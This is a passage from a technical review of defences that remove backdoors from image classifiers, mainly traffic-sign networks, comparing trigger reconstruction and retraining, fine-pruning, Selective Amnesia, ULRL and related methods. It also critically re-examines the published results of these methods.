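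Every detection method therefore needs an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detection method from that. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is smaller than any natural feature that could do the same job, and ABS assumes that it acts through a single neuron. The wing and the antlers are examples of such an assumption failing.

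The result is less discouraging for traffic signs because regulations fix what a stop sign looks like. A person who sees a yellow square in a reconstructed pattern therefore knows that it shouldn't affect the classification. The argument assumes that no such knowledge from outside the data is available. This knowledge helps only if the search produces a pattern that a person can recognise.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that a defender can in some cases remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Suppose the correct outputs follow a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the output for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a large random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The network never receives x itself, and both inputs it does receive look like random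 noise, so a trigger in x cannot take effect. Repeating this with many values of r evens out the network's ordinary errors.

The proof depends only on the task, so it holds even when the network's backdoor is undetectable. It requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitable structure. Classifying photographs of road signs has no known structure of this sort. For example, one can't add random noise to a photograph of a stop sign, classify the result, and then subtract the effect of the noise from the label. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for a sign classifier, and experiments are needed to test whether retraining removes a backdoor that no scan has found.

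## Retraining on reconstructed triggers

The defender stamps the reconstructed pattern on clean pictures, keeps the correct labels, and continues training the network. Outputting "stop" for a yield sign with the pattern on it now counts as an error, so lowering the loss weakens the link between the pattern and "stop". The defender hopes the attacker's trigger will lose its effect too, because it works through the same neurons as the pattern.

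### The retraining step of Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues call this step unlearning. They take a clean 10 percent sample of the original training pictures, stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the sample, leave every label unchanged, and train for one epoch (a single pass through the data). For the German signs, the sample is about 3,500 pictures, 700 of them with the trigger.

They had the real triggers for all their networks, so they could measure the attack success rate (ASR) directly. They also repeated the retraining with the real trigger in place of the reconstructed one, and with no trigger at all. These are the ASRs of the real trigger, in percent:

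| Network | Before | After, reconstructed trigger | After, real trigger | After, clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| German traffic signs | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.0 | 95.10 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Faces, square trigger built around chosen neurons | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.0 | 10.91 |
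| Faces, watermark trigger built around chosen neurons | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first four networks, retraining for one pass over clean pictures had almost no effect on the backdoor, but retraining with the reconstructed trigger was effective. The reconstructed trigger worked as well as the real one on the traffic signs and somewhat worse on the faces.

In the last two networks, the reconstructed pattern looked quite unlike the real trigger. But retraining on clean pictures alone also removed most or all of the backdoor in both, so they provide little evidence about how closely the pattern must match the trigger for the repair to work.

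Clean accuracy fell most in the traffic-sign network, from 96.51 to 92.91 percent. Retraining on clean pictures alone lowered it even further, to 92.02 percent, so the stamped pictures probably weren't the cause. One more epoch on a tenth of the data seems to be enough to lower this network's accuracy by about four points.

The method also works against several backdoors if the defender repeats it. In the traffic-sign network where a single scan had found only one of nine triggers, three rounds of scanning and retraining lowered the attack success rate of every trigger to below 5 percent. In a network with a separate trigger for each of the 43 classes, retraining against all 43 reconstructed patterns lowered the average rate to 2.83 percent.

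### The loop from Audi and Twente

Dhonthi and colleagues object that Neural Cleanse picks its retraining pictures at random, so the retraining may not work as intended. They choose the stamped pictures by the errors the pattern causes, and they repeat scanning and retraining until the scan finds nothing. Their patterns, which they call masks, come from ABS, the scan for compromised neurons. Another detection method could replace ABS if it outputs patterns.

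The defender sets two numbers. One is top_p, the number of classes to concentrate on, and the other is δ, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. A round then goes like this:

1. Stamp one mask on every clean picture and run the network on the results.
2. Enter the outputs in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each output class.
3. Count the false positives of each class, which are the pictures in its column that belong to another class.
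4. Pick the top_p classes with the most false positives. Put the pictures behind those false positives into the retraining set, with the mask still on them and with their true labels.
5. Do the same for every other mask.
6. Add all the clean pictures without a mask, so that the network doesn't forget how to read ordinary signs.
7. Shuffle this set, split it into a training part and a validation part, and retrain the network.
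8. Scan the retrained network with ABS. If the scan finds no mask, the repair is finished. Otherwise start another round, unless accuracy on a separate validation set has dropped by more than δ.

The published pseudocode gets the accuracy limit wrong. It continues the loop as long as

accuracy(repaired) − accuracy(original) ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 8 points and retraining has ruined the network, taking it from 94 to 20 percent. The difference is −74, which is below 8, so the loop carries on. It would stop only if retraining had *raised* accuracy by more than 8 points. A negative δ doesn't help either, because the two accuracies are equal at the start and the loop would never begin. The text around the pseudocode describes a limit on the loss, so the condition should be

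accuracy(original) − accuracy(repaired) ≤ δ

The pseudocode also never replaces the old masks with those from the new scan, although a second round makes little sense without that step. Both are probably mistakes in the write-up and not in the program that produced the results, but anyone implementing the method from the paper has to correct them.

### One round with four classes

Take a network that knows four signs and a clean set with 100 pictures of each. ABS has found one mask, and the network gives these outputs for the 400 stamped pictures (the numbers are invented):

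| True class | Output: stop | Output: yield | Output: limit 50 | Output: wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 96 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yield | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Limit 50 | 62 | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| Wild animals | 48 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| **False positives** | **180** | **7** | **13** | **9** |

The "stop" column holds 276 pictures, of which 96 are stop signs and 180 are false positives. With top_p = 1, "stop" is the only class whose false positives go into the retraining set. These are 70 yield signs, 62 speed-limit signs and 48 wild-animal signs, all stamped with the mask and correctly labelled. With the 400 clean pictures, the set contains 580. It excludes the other 29 errors and the 191 stamped pictures that the network classified correctly.

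After the retraining, ABS scans the network again. If it finds a new mask that pushes pictures towards "yield", the next confusion matrix will have its largest count in the "yield" column, and the next round of retraining will concentrate on that class.

This way of choosing pictures has a side effect that Dhonthi and colleagues don't discuss. A false positive for "stop" is by definition some other sign, so the 180 stamped pictures include no stop signs. In this training data, the pattern always appears with a label other than "stop", and the network can lower its loss by learning that association. It might then misread a real stop sign that has the pattern on it. For a car, this would be worse than the original backdoor, which made it stop unnecessarily.

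A larger top_p hardly changes the imbalance. With top_p = 4, the retraining set would also include the four misread stop signs, alongside 205 stamped pictures of other signs. The sample in Neural Cleanse doesn't depend on the network's outputs, so it should include some stamped stop signs and is less exposed to this problem. Nobody has measured whether the effect occurs in practice. A defender can guard against it by adding stamped pictures of the target class to the retraining set, and can check for it by testing the repaired network on such pictures.

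### Results on six traffic-sign networks

Dhonthi and colleagues tested the loop on three network designs with 30,203, 130,091 and 516,139 adjustable parameters. The smallest has four convolutional layers and the other two have five, each followed by one fully connected layer. They trained each design once on clean German signs and once on signs poisoned with the yellow patch. They gave ABS one clean picture per class, 43 in all, and used the 12,630 pictures of the test set for retraining.

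They accepted a mask if it misled the network on more than 20 percent of the 43 classes, or at least nine. According to the paper, a higher limit would have left no masks at all. This is odd, because the accepted masks had attack success rates of 81 to 98 percent on the poisoned networks. A pattern that turned nearly every sign into "stop" would pass almost any limit.

One explanation is that the limit applies to errors within a single class, while the reported ASR counts any wrong output. In that case, the masks would cause errors spread across several classes. The published confusion matrices for the smallest design are consistent with this, since errors concentrate in several columns even for the poisoned network, although the poisoning targeted only "stop".

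ABS also found masks in all three clean networks, with ASRs of 67 to 76 percent, so the loop had something to repair in all six. The next table gives the number of compromised neurons that ABS found, with the ASR of their masks in brackets, before the repair and after one round:

| Network | Before | top_p = 43 | top_p = 35 | top_p = 25 | top_p = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, small | 1 (67%) | 1 (41%) | 1 (35%) | 0 | 0 |
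| Clean, medium | 3 (76%) | 1 (90%) | 2 (85%) | 1 (65%) | 0 |
| Clean, large | 3 (71%) | 2 (68%) | 1 (64%) | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned, small | 4 (98%) | 3 (92%) | 3 (80%) | 1 (63%) | 0 |
| Poisoned, medium | 3 (93%) | 2 (93%) | 2 (64%) | 1 (71%) | 1 (38%) |
| Poisoned, large | 2 (81%) | 1 (91%) | 1 (43%) | 0 | 0 |

One round was enough in five of the six networks when top_p was 15, but it was never enough when top_p was 43, which leaves no class out.

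The ASR rose in three cases. In the medium clean network, for example, the remaining mask at top_p = 43 misled the network on 90 percent of the pictures, up from 76 percent. The two figures come from different masks, though, because ABS reconstructs new masks at each scan. A round of retraining can weaken the old patterns and still leave, or create, a more effective one.

Dhonthi and colleagues then repeated the rounds with δ set to 8 percent and counted the remaining neurons after each. This is how many rounds each network needed before the scan found nothing:

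| Network | top_p = 43 | top_p = 35 | top_p = 25 | top_p = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, small | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, medium | not within 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean, large | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoned, small | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Poisoned, medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Poisoned, large | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Three rounds brought the number of neurons found by the scans to zero in 23 of the 24 runs, not in all of them as the paper's text implies. In the exception, the medium clean network at top_p = 43, the scans found one neuron, then two, then one again.

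The repair reduced accuracy, and a larger top_p reduced it more. The smaller networks lost at most five percent after three rounds. Dhonthi and colleagues set the limit on accuracy loss at 8 percent so that every network could go through at least two rounds, which suggests that the larger ones lost more. A five-point loss is large for a sign classifier, since a network that starts at 94 percent would then misread 11 signs in 100 instead of 6.

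They also suggest that small networks may be safer, since ABS found one compromised neuron in the small clean network and three in each of the larger clean ones. But in the poisoned networks the number fell with size, from four to three to two, so the six networks don't support a general rule about size.

### Did the yellow patch stop working?

The tables above don't settle this question because they report ASRs for the masks that ABS reconstructed. The paper gives no ASR for the real yellow patch on these six networks, before or after the repair, although Dhonthi and colleagues had the patch because they had planted it. They attribute the high ASRs on the poisoned networks to ABS finding the planted pattern, but they report no comparison between the masks and the patch.

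In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues tried to repair the face network with the square trigger by switching off the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed pattern. With 30 percent of the neurons off, the reconstructed pattern had an ASR of only 10.1 percent, but the real trigger still had an ASR of 87.3 percent. Someone testing with only the reconstructed pattern would have considered the network nearly repaired.

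ABS supplies the patterns for retraining and is also used to decide when the repair is finished. Retraining makes the network resist the kind of pattern that ABS finds, so a later ABS scan would probably find less even if the yellow patch still worked. ABS looks for single neurons that can change the output, and retraining could plausibly weaken each of them while several together still respond to the patch. ABS already had more difficulty finding backdoors that Liu and colleagues had deliberately spread over many neurons. A scan with another method, such as Neural Cleanse, would have been a more independent check.

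The paper lists an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0 percent wherever the scan found no neuron. These zeros are almost certainly not measurements, because there was no mask to stamp on the pictures, and the network's ordinary errors alone would keep the ASR above zero.

Another problem is that the network is retrained on the test set, all 12,630 pictures with their correct labels. Networks of this kind reach about 99 percent accuracy on pictures they were trained on. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ASRs come from these pictures or from the 43 used by ABS, but the values fit the test set better. For example, no whole number of errors on 43 pictures gives the 67.43 percent reported for the single mask of the small clean network. If the ASRs after the repair also come from the test set, they may be lower than they would be on new pictures, because a trigger is probably less likely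 to make the network misclassify a picture it was trained on.

Using the test set also gives the defender an unusually large clean set, more than a third the size of the training data. The paper has no results for a defender with only a few hundred clean images, which may be all that someone who downloaded a network has.

The results on the six networks show only that ABS stops finding masks after retraining, but the repair may still have worked. Retraining on stamped pictures with correct labels removed the planted trigger from Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network, and the loop from Audi and Twente relies on the same mechanism.

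### Does it help to leave classes out?

The argument for a small top_p is that a large one puts too many stamped pictures in the retraining set. In the small poisoned network, ABS found four masks with an average ASR of 98 percent. With top_p = 43, each picture goes into the retraining set once for every mask that makes the network misclassify it. The set then contains 4 × 0.98 × 12,630 ≈ 49,000 stamped pictures and 12,630 clean ones. Stamped pictures make up four fifths of the training data, compared with one fifth in Neural Cleanse, so the network may well get worse at classifying ordinary signs.

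With a small top_p, the clean pictures have more weight, and the stamped ones concentrate on the classes that attract most of the errors. For a planted backdoor with a single target class, these stamped pictures should be the ones that matter. The rest are partly noise, because the network might have misclassified some of them even without the mask, for example by mistaking a speed limit of 50 for one of 80.

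The accuracy results fit this argument, but the backdoor results are less clear. At top_p = 15, nearly every network needed fewer rounds before the scans stopped finding anything. At 25, however, the small and medium poisoned networks needed three rounds, one more than at 43. The paper reports only one set of results for each setting, and training is partly random, so a difference of one round or one neuron could easily come from shuffling the pictures differently.

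The experiment also lacks the decisive control, retraining on the clean test pictures alone (top_p = 0). The best results came from the smallest top_p that Dhonthi and colleagues tried, the setting closest to this control. Perhaps clean pictures alone would also have made the masks disappear from the ABS scan. On Wang and colleagues' traffic signs, retraining on clean pictures left the real trigger with an ASR of 95.69 percent. If such retraining still produced an empty ABS scan, the scan would be poor evidence of a repair.

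The same gap makes it hard to choose top_p for a new network. A value between 1 and 15 might work even better, or it might leave out the attacker's target class if the masks mostly reveal ordinary weaknesses that push pictures into other classes.

### Weakening the neurons instead

Dhonthi and colleagues also tried a repair without retraining. They took the compromised neurons from the ABS scan of the poisoned networks and reduced the weights leading into them by 40, 50 or 60 percent. The repair didn't work in the small network, where all four compromised neurons remained and the ASR went from 97.69 to 97.68 percent. It didn't work in the medium one either, where the ASR dropped from 93 to 80 percent and then rose to 98 percent with the stronger reductions. Only the large network improved, from 81 to 53 percent, with one compromised neuron left.

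They suspect that ABS identifies too few neurons for this, and the results from Neural Cleanse support them. In one layer of the traffic-sign network there, the 1 percent of neurons that responded most to the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues had to switch off nearly 30 percent to stop it because the others could take over. Pruning them brought the ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points.

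The way ABS works may be another reason. ABS sets a neuron's activation directly, without using its input weights, so a neuron with reduced input weights looks as suspicious as before. ABS uses those weights only later, when it searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

For a direct comparison, Dhonthi and colleagues trained a seventh network with the design and the poisoning method from the Neural Cleanse paper. They repaired one copy with the recipe of Wang and colleagues and another with their own loop:

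| | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 97.27 | 96.45 |
| Neural Cleanse retraining | 94.25 | 19.18 |
| Strategic retraining | 95.77 | 5.38 |

On these figures, the loop is better on both measures. Its attack success rate (ASR) may even be close to the lowest possible value, since ordinary errors alone would produce an ASR of about 4 percent if any wrong output counts as a successful attack.

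The figure for Neural Cleanse is surprising because Wang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.14 percent after the same recipe on the same kind of network and data. They counted only pictures that ended up in the target class, which explains part of the difference, since at an accuracy of 94.25 percent ordinary mistakes account for roughly 6 of the 19 points. The other 13 must have another cause, perhaps a worse reconstruction of the trigger or an unlucky run. The paper doesn't mention the earlier result or state whether the ASRs in the comparison were measured with the planted trigger or a reconstructed one.

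The two repairs also differed in the amount of data and training. Neural Cleanse trained for one epoch on about 3,500 pictures. The loop, if it ran as in the other experiments, had 12,630 clean pictures plus the stamped ones and could go through several rounds. The comparison therefore shows only that a longer repair with more data beat a shorter one on one network. Testing whether selection by false positives helps would require giving both methods the same masks, the same clean pictures and the same amount of training.

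### Triggers that vary with the picture

Both recipes stamp one fixed pattern on every picture, so they prepare the network for the wrong trigger if the real one is a change of style that depends on the picture, such as a filter that gives every scene the colours of a sunrise.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) presents MARTINI, a method for such cases. It replaces the stamp with a small image generator. An encoder turns a clean picture into an inner representation, a trainable layer shifts that representation, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. MARTINI trains this layer so that the new pictures still look much like the originals but the network under repair misclassifies them. Because the change happens in the inner representation, it can differ from picture to picture. As before, the defender then gives the generated pictures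 their correct labels and retrains the network on them.

Across 14 kinds of backdoor attack, MARTINI lowered the average attack success rate from 96.56 to 5.17 percent. The best of 12 other removal methods reached 26.56 percent in the same tests. A defender faces a single unknown trigger, though, so the worst result matters more than the average. The generator can also only make changes that leave the picture recognisable, so it may not be able to reproduce a trigger such as "the sign stands in front of a field", which replaces the whole background.

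### When the reconstruction fails

The defender could also use a different repair when reconstruction fails. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) choose the repair by the size of the reconstructed mask. If the mask is compact, which suggests that the search has found a real patch-like trigger, they retrain against it. A large, diffuse mask suggests that the search has failed, so they briefly train on clean images instead.

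Their retraining also changes far fewer parameters. It leaves a layer's original weights W untouched and adds a low-rank adapter, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others, W has 262,144 weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (512 + 512) = 8,192. This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is usually used to adapt large models with little compute.

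The same adapters help to find the target class. For each class in turn, Arazzi and Nocera train a fresh adapter on examples of that class and look at the change it makes to the layer. If the network already has a shortcut to the class, a small change in line with the existing weights should be enough. They measure the size of the change relative to W and its alignment with W, convert both to scores across all classes, and pick the class with the highest value of

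(alignment score) − (size score)

The method searches for the backdoor's target class twice, once with clean pictures and once with synthetic pictures generated from the network itself. In about 70 percent of the backdoored networks, both runs gave the same class, and that class was correct 98.4 percent of the time. When the runs disagree, the method repairs a few candidate classes instead of one.

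For the repair, they run a Neural Cleanse search from three starting points, keep the smallest mask, stamp the pattern on 2,000 clean pictures with correct labels, and train only the adapter, mixing in unstamped pictures. On German signs, averaged over four network designs, the results were:

| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99 | 7.2 | 91.4 |
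| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 99 | 3.2 | 90.3 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 86 | 18.4 | 93.8 |

The average for warping includes one poor result, in DenseNet, where the ASR only fell from 99 to 49 percent. In three of the designs, the ASR ended between 3 and 7 percent. The table covers only networks in which the method identified the correct target class, which it did in 85 percent of the traffic-sign cases.

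Choosing between the two repairs makes sense in principle. Wang and colleagues found that clean pictures alone are nearly useless against a small patch, and a fixed pattern can't represent a warp. But the paper doesn't show how much the choice improves results. In a separate breakdown, where every network gets the adapter repair regardless of mask size, the average ASR is 19.6 percent, almost the same as the 19.9 percent in the main result. The paper also doesn't state the mask size at which the method switches repairs. For one attack, it describes the reconstructed masks as large and diffuse in one place, but as compact, with 30 to 50 of 1,024 pixels, in another.

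The Narcissus attack poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. None of the detection methods that Arazzi and Nocera tried could reliably identify its target class. When they supplied the correct class themselves, the repair reduced the attack success rate on German traffic signs to zero in three network designs and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

Repairing every class avoids the need to identify the target but can greatly reduce accuracy. In a test on a ten-class network with a patch trigger, repairing only the target class left an ASR of 3 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas repairing all ten left an ASR of 5 percent and lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. This is better support for concentrating on a few classes than anything in the traffic-sign study, although an adapter with so few weights may degrade more from ten patterns than a whole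 network would.

The method can also leave a network unchanged, which matters when there may be no backdoor. Among 48 clean networks, it wrongly started a repair in 12. Ten of these false alarms came from the 24 networks with ten classes, and two from the 24 with many classes, which included the sign classifiers. The unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at most. The loss could not exceed five points because the method rejects any version of the network that has lost more than that.

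Among the versions within that limit, it keeps the one with the lowest ASR. The paper doesn't say which trigger this ASR refers to. If it is the planted one, a real defender, who doesn't know that trigger, can't apply the rule. The answer matters because the result of one test depended entirely on it. Arazzi and Nocera trained a network with a trigger spread across the whole image and designed to hide from their scan. During the repair, the trigger's ASR swung between 0 and 100 percent from one epoch to the next. They report that there was always a good version to pick, but they could measure the trigger's ASR when choosing.

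## Retraining without reconstructing a trigger

A search for the trigger can fail, and the defender often can't tell when it has. Several types of repair method skip the search. They retrain the network only on clean images, but modify the training so that it also affects a backdoor those images don't activate.

### Why clean pictures leave a backdoor in place

The simplest repair is plain fine-tuning, in which the defender briefly continues training the network on clean, correctly labelled images. It often fails, as it did in Gu and colleagues' Swedish test and in most of Wang and colleagues' networks.

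One reason is that the neurons of a backdoor may be idle on clean pictures. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight grew slightly. For a weight that leads from an inner neuron to an output, the gradient is

(error at the output) × (activation of the neuron)

If a neuron responds only to a yellow patch, its activation on an ordinary yield sign is zero. The gradient for each weight leading out of the neuron is proportional to that activation, so it is also zero and the weight doesn't change. The weights leading into the neuron don't change either, because a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero also blocks the gradient when its input is negative. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) give this as the reason fine-tuning leaves backdoor neurons unchanged.

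Some backdoors share neurons with ordinary recognition, and the effect of retraining on them depends on the size of the network's error. Suppose the network gives a clean yield sign a probability of 0.99 for "yield", an error of 0.01 at that output. If the same sign with a yellow patch got a probability of only 0.01, the error would be 0.99, and one training step would push 99 times as hard. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, they can retrain only on the clean sign, which produces the small error.

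Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, derive this second point from a linear approximation of the network, in which retraining changes the weights by

Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (y − f(X))

Here X are the retraining pictures, Φ holds the gradients of the network's outputs on them, λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation, y are the labels, and f(X) are the outputs before retraining. A well-trained network already gives the right answer on most clean pictures, so y − f(X) is close to zero and the weights barely change.

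Plain fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. Liu and colleagues used it to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) in a face recogniser from 100 percent to zero. In a speech recogniser, the ASR fell only from 77 to 43.5 percent, and in a traffic-sign detector only from 99.1 to 92.1 percent.

### Fine-pruning

If the backdoor sits in neurons that are idle on clean pictures, the defender can remove those neurons. Liu and colleagues do this before they fine-tune:

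1. Run the clean pictures through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure the accuracy. Repeat with the next one.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 4 percent in their tests of pruning.
4. Fine-tune what is left of the network on the clean pictures.

Removing the first neurons changes nothing, because they respond to neither clean nor triggered images. Removing more disables the backdoor, and accuracy on clean images falls only after that. In the three networks tested, the attack success rate collapsed once 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons were gone. The defender can't observe this collapse, so they keep removing neurons until accuracy on clean images drops.

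The traffic-sign test used a copy of the BadNets detector in which a Post-it note leads to a random wrong class:

| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7 | 92.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 87.3 | 28.8 |

The ASR here is the share of clean accuracy that the network loses when the trigger is present. At an ASR of 28.8 percent, the repaired network correctly classified about 62 percent of the signs with a Post-it, up from about 1 percent. This is a large improvement, but a drop in accuracy from 87 to 62 percent because of a sticker is still a serious fault in a car.

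An attacker who expects pruning can design a backdoor that survives it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its idle neurons, and trained the remainder on poisoned data, which forced the backdoor into neurons that clean pictures also use. They then put the removed neurons back and lowered their biases so that they stayed idle. Pruning this network removes only the idle neurons and leaves the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning can still change the neurons that carry the backdoor, because clean pictures activate them. On the traffic signs, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack's success rate from 89.9 to 41.9 percent, and fine-pruning lowered it to 36.6 percent.

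The attacker thus seems to have to put the backdoor either in neurons that pruning removes or in neurons that fine-tuning changes. But Liu and colleagues admit they can't rule out that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Their results were an important first step in 2018, but fine-pruning has done much worse in later tests.

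### Selective Amnesia

Since a small error produces a small change, *Selective Amnesia* (SEAM) makes the error large on purpose. The network first forgets its whole task, including any backdoor, and then relearns only the part that the defender wants:

1. Take a small set of clean pictures and give each one a random wrong label. Draw new wrong labels for every pass through the set.
2. Train on them until the network does little better than guessing. With 43 classes, Zhu and colleagues stop when its accuracy on these pictures falls below 2/43, or 4.7 percent.
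3. Train on other clean pictures with correct labels until accuracy is back to 97 percent of its original value.

In the linear approximation, wrong labels maximize y − f(X) for a given set of pictures, so no other labelling disturbs an unknown backdoor more. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 92 percent accuracy and a 99 percent attack success rate (ASR). They trained ten copies for one pass over 1,000 clean pictures, with 100 wrong labels in the first copy, 200 in the second, and so on. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

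The recovery step should restore sign recognition but not the backdoor, because the recovery pictures resemble ordinary signs more than signs with a trigger. This is the weaker half of the argument, since it depends on how differently the network represents the two kinds of picture. Recovery is quick because the wrong labels mostly change the layers near the output. A network trained from scratch on a tenth of the German signs reached 72.12 percent accuracy, while one made to forget and then retrained on the same amount of data reached 97.16 percent.

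The forgetting set was 0.1 percent the size of the training data, which for the German signs is about 39 pictures, fewer than one per class. The recovery set was 10 percent, or about 3,900 pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested four network designs with two attacks. One attack uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass. The other merges the sign classifier with a small extra network that recognises a 4 × 4 pattern of black and white pixels. In all eight networks, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to below 1 percent, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

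Zhu and colleagues claim that their method vastly outperforms earlier ones, but their own traffic-sign results don't support this when clean data is plentiful. They score repairs by what they call fidelity:

(accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before

With 10 percent of the data, fine-pruning scored higher than SEAM in all four networks with the reflection trigger, and Neural Cleanse's retraining scored higher in all four with the pixel pattern. SEAM was faster on the German signs, taking 4 to 40 minutes depending on the network, compared with 12 to 83 minutes for fine-pruning and 44 minutes to almost 4 hours for Neural Cleanse.

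SEAM leads more clearly when there is less clean data. The table gives the fidelity for one network design with the pixel pattern. Neural attention distillation, the strongest competing method in this test, fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate the copy.

| Clean data, German signs | SEAM (%) | Neural attention distillation (%) | Plain continued training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
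| 10 percent, about 3,900 pictures | 97.99 | 90.15 | 49.97 |
| 1 percent, about 390 pictures | 94.72 | 59.35 | – |
| 0.1 percent, about 39 pictures | 88.89 | 21.08 | – |

The result in the last row is hard to believe. A fidelity of 88.89 percent requires an accuracy of at least 87 percent after the repair, but 39 pictures can't include all 43 classes. If the training set had its usual size, the network must have kept much of its accuracy on the classes missing from those pictures.

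The method did somewhat worse against a poisoning attack that leaves all labels correct. On CIFAR-10, this attack's ASR fell from 88–100 percent to below 10 percent, but not to nearly zero. Running the method on CIFAR-10 networks without backdoors lowered their accuracy by about 1 point.

### Forgetting as a diagnosis

*Selective Amnesia* applies forgetting to the whole network. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) describes ULRL (unlearn and relearn), which uses forgetting only to find suspect neurons and then reverses the forgetting. These are the output neurons, one per class, so the method is looking for suspect classes.

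The defender trains the network to increase its loss on a few clean pictures until its accuracy on them falls below 20 percent. The defender then measures how far the weights into each output have moved and uses medians, much as Neural Cleanse does, to flag outputs with unusually large changes. Min and colleagues expect the target class to stand out because strengthening the backdoor's features is an easy way to make the network misclassify clean pictures.

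The defender restores the original weights, replaces those of the flagged outputs with random numbers, and fine-tunes the whole network. The loss for this step is

(loss on clean pictures) + α · Σ cos(w, w_orig)

where the sum runs over the flagged outputs, w holds an output's current weights and w_orig its original ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it pushes the new weights away from the old ones, so that the output stops responding to the same combination of features.

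Min and colleagues apply these steps to a CIFAR-10 network. A faint picture blended into the whole image makes the network output class 0, with an ASR of 99.92 percent. After the forgetting step, outputs 0 and 6 scored 23.20 and 12.43, both above the cut-off of 3.5. Output 0 was the real target, and output 6 was a false alarm. Resetting both changed only 2 × (512 + 1) = 1,026 parameters. After eight passes over the clean pictures, the ASR was 0.49 percent, and clean accuracy had fallen from 93.47 to 90.43 percent.

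For the German signs, α was only 0.001. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the added term could change the loss by at most 0.002 per flagged output. Pushing the weights away from their old direction can hardly have mattered there, and the random reset and ordinary fine-tuning probably produced nearly all of the effect.

The paper tests the method with 1 percent of the training data, about nine pictures per sign class. Its traffic-sign averages are misleading, though, because they include an attack called Blind that had already wrecked the network. Its clean accuracy was 42.56 percent before any repair, and no carmaker would accept such a classifier. Repairing it raised accuracy by about 54 points, which turns a small average loss into a gain of 5.18 points. These are the averages for the other eight attacks:

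| Method, about 390 clean pictures | Change in clean accuracy (points) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | −0.4 | 41.7 |
| I-BAU | −40.8 | 45.5 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| Feature shift tuning (FST) | −9.1 | 8.4 |
| ULRL | −1.0 | 0.0 |

ULRL is the best of these by a clear margin, but its designers ran the comparison and tuned its learning rate and α for each dataset. The method also assumes that the backdoor shows up in the weights of a few outputs. If an attacker gave every class its own trigger, no output would stand out.

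### Adversarial fine-tuning

The defender can also replace the missing triggered pictures with pictures that fool the current network. Adversarial fine-tuning repeats two steps. It looks for small changes to clean pictures that make the network wrong, then trains the network to give the right answer on the changed pictures. Written as one objective, this is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

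where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a clean picture with label y, δ is the change, and ε limits its size. The inner maximum looks for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. In practice, the training usually includes a loss on unchanged pictures as well, so that the network keeps its accuracy.

A toy classifier with two inputs shows how this works. One input measures shape and is 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a yield sign. The other measures how yellow one corner is, from 0 for ordinary signs to 1 for a sign with a yellow patch. The classifier computes

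score = 2.8 × shape + 9.6 × yellow

and outputs "stop" when the score is positive. A plain yield sign scores −2.8, which is correct. With a patch it scores −2.8 + 9.6 = 6.8, so the classifier has a backdoor.

Plain fine-tuning on the yield sign can't change the weight of 9.6 on yellow, because the yellow input is 0, so the weight's gradient is also 0. It can only increase the weight on shape, and it does so slowly because the network already classifies the sign correctly.

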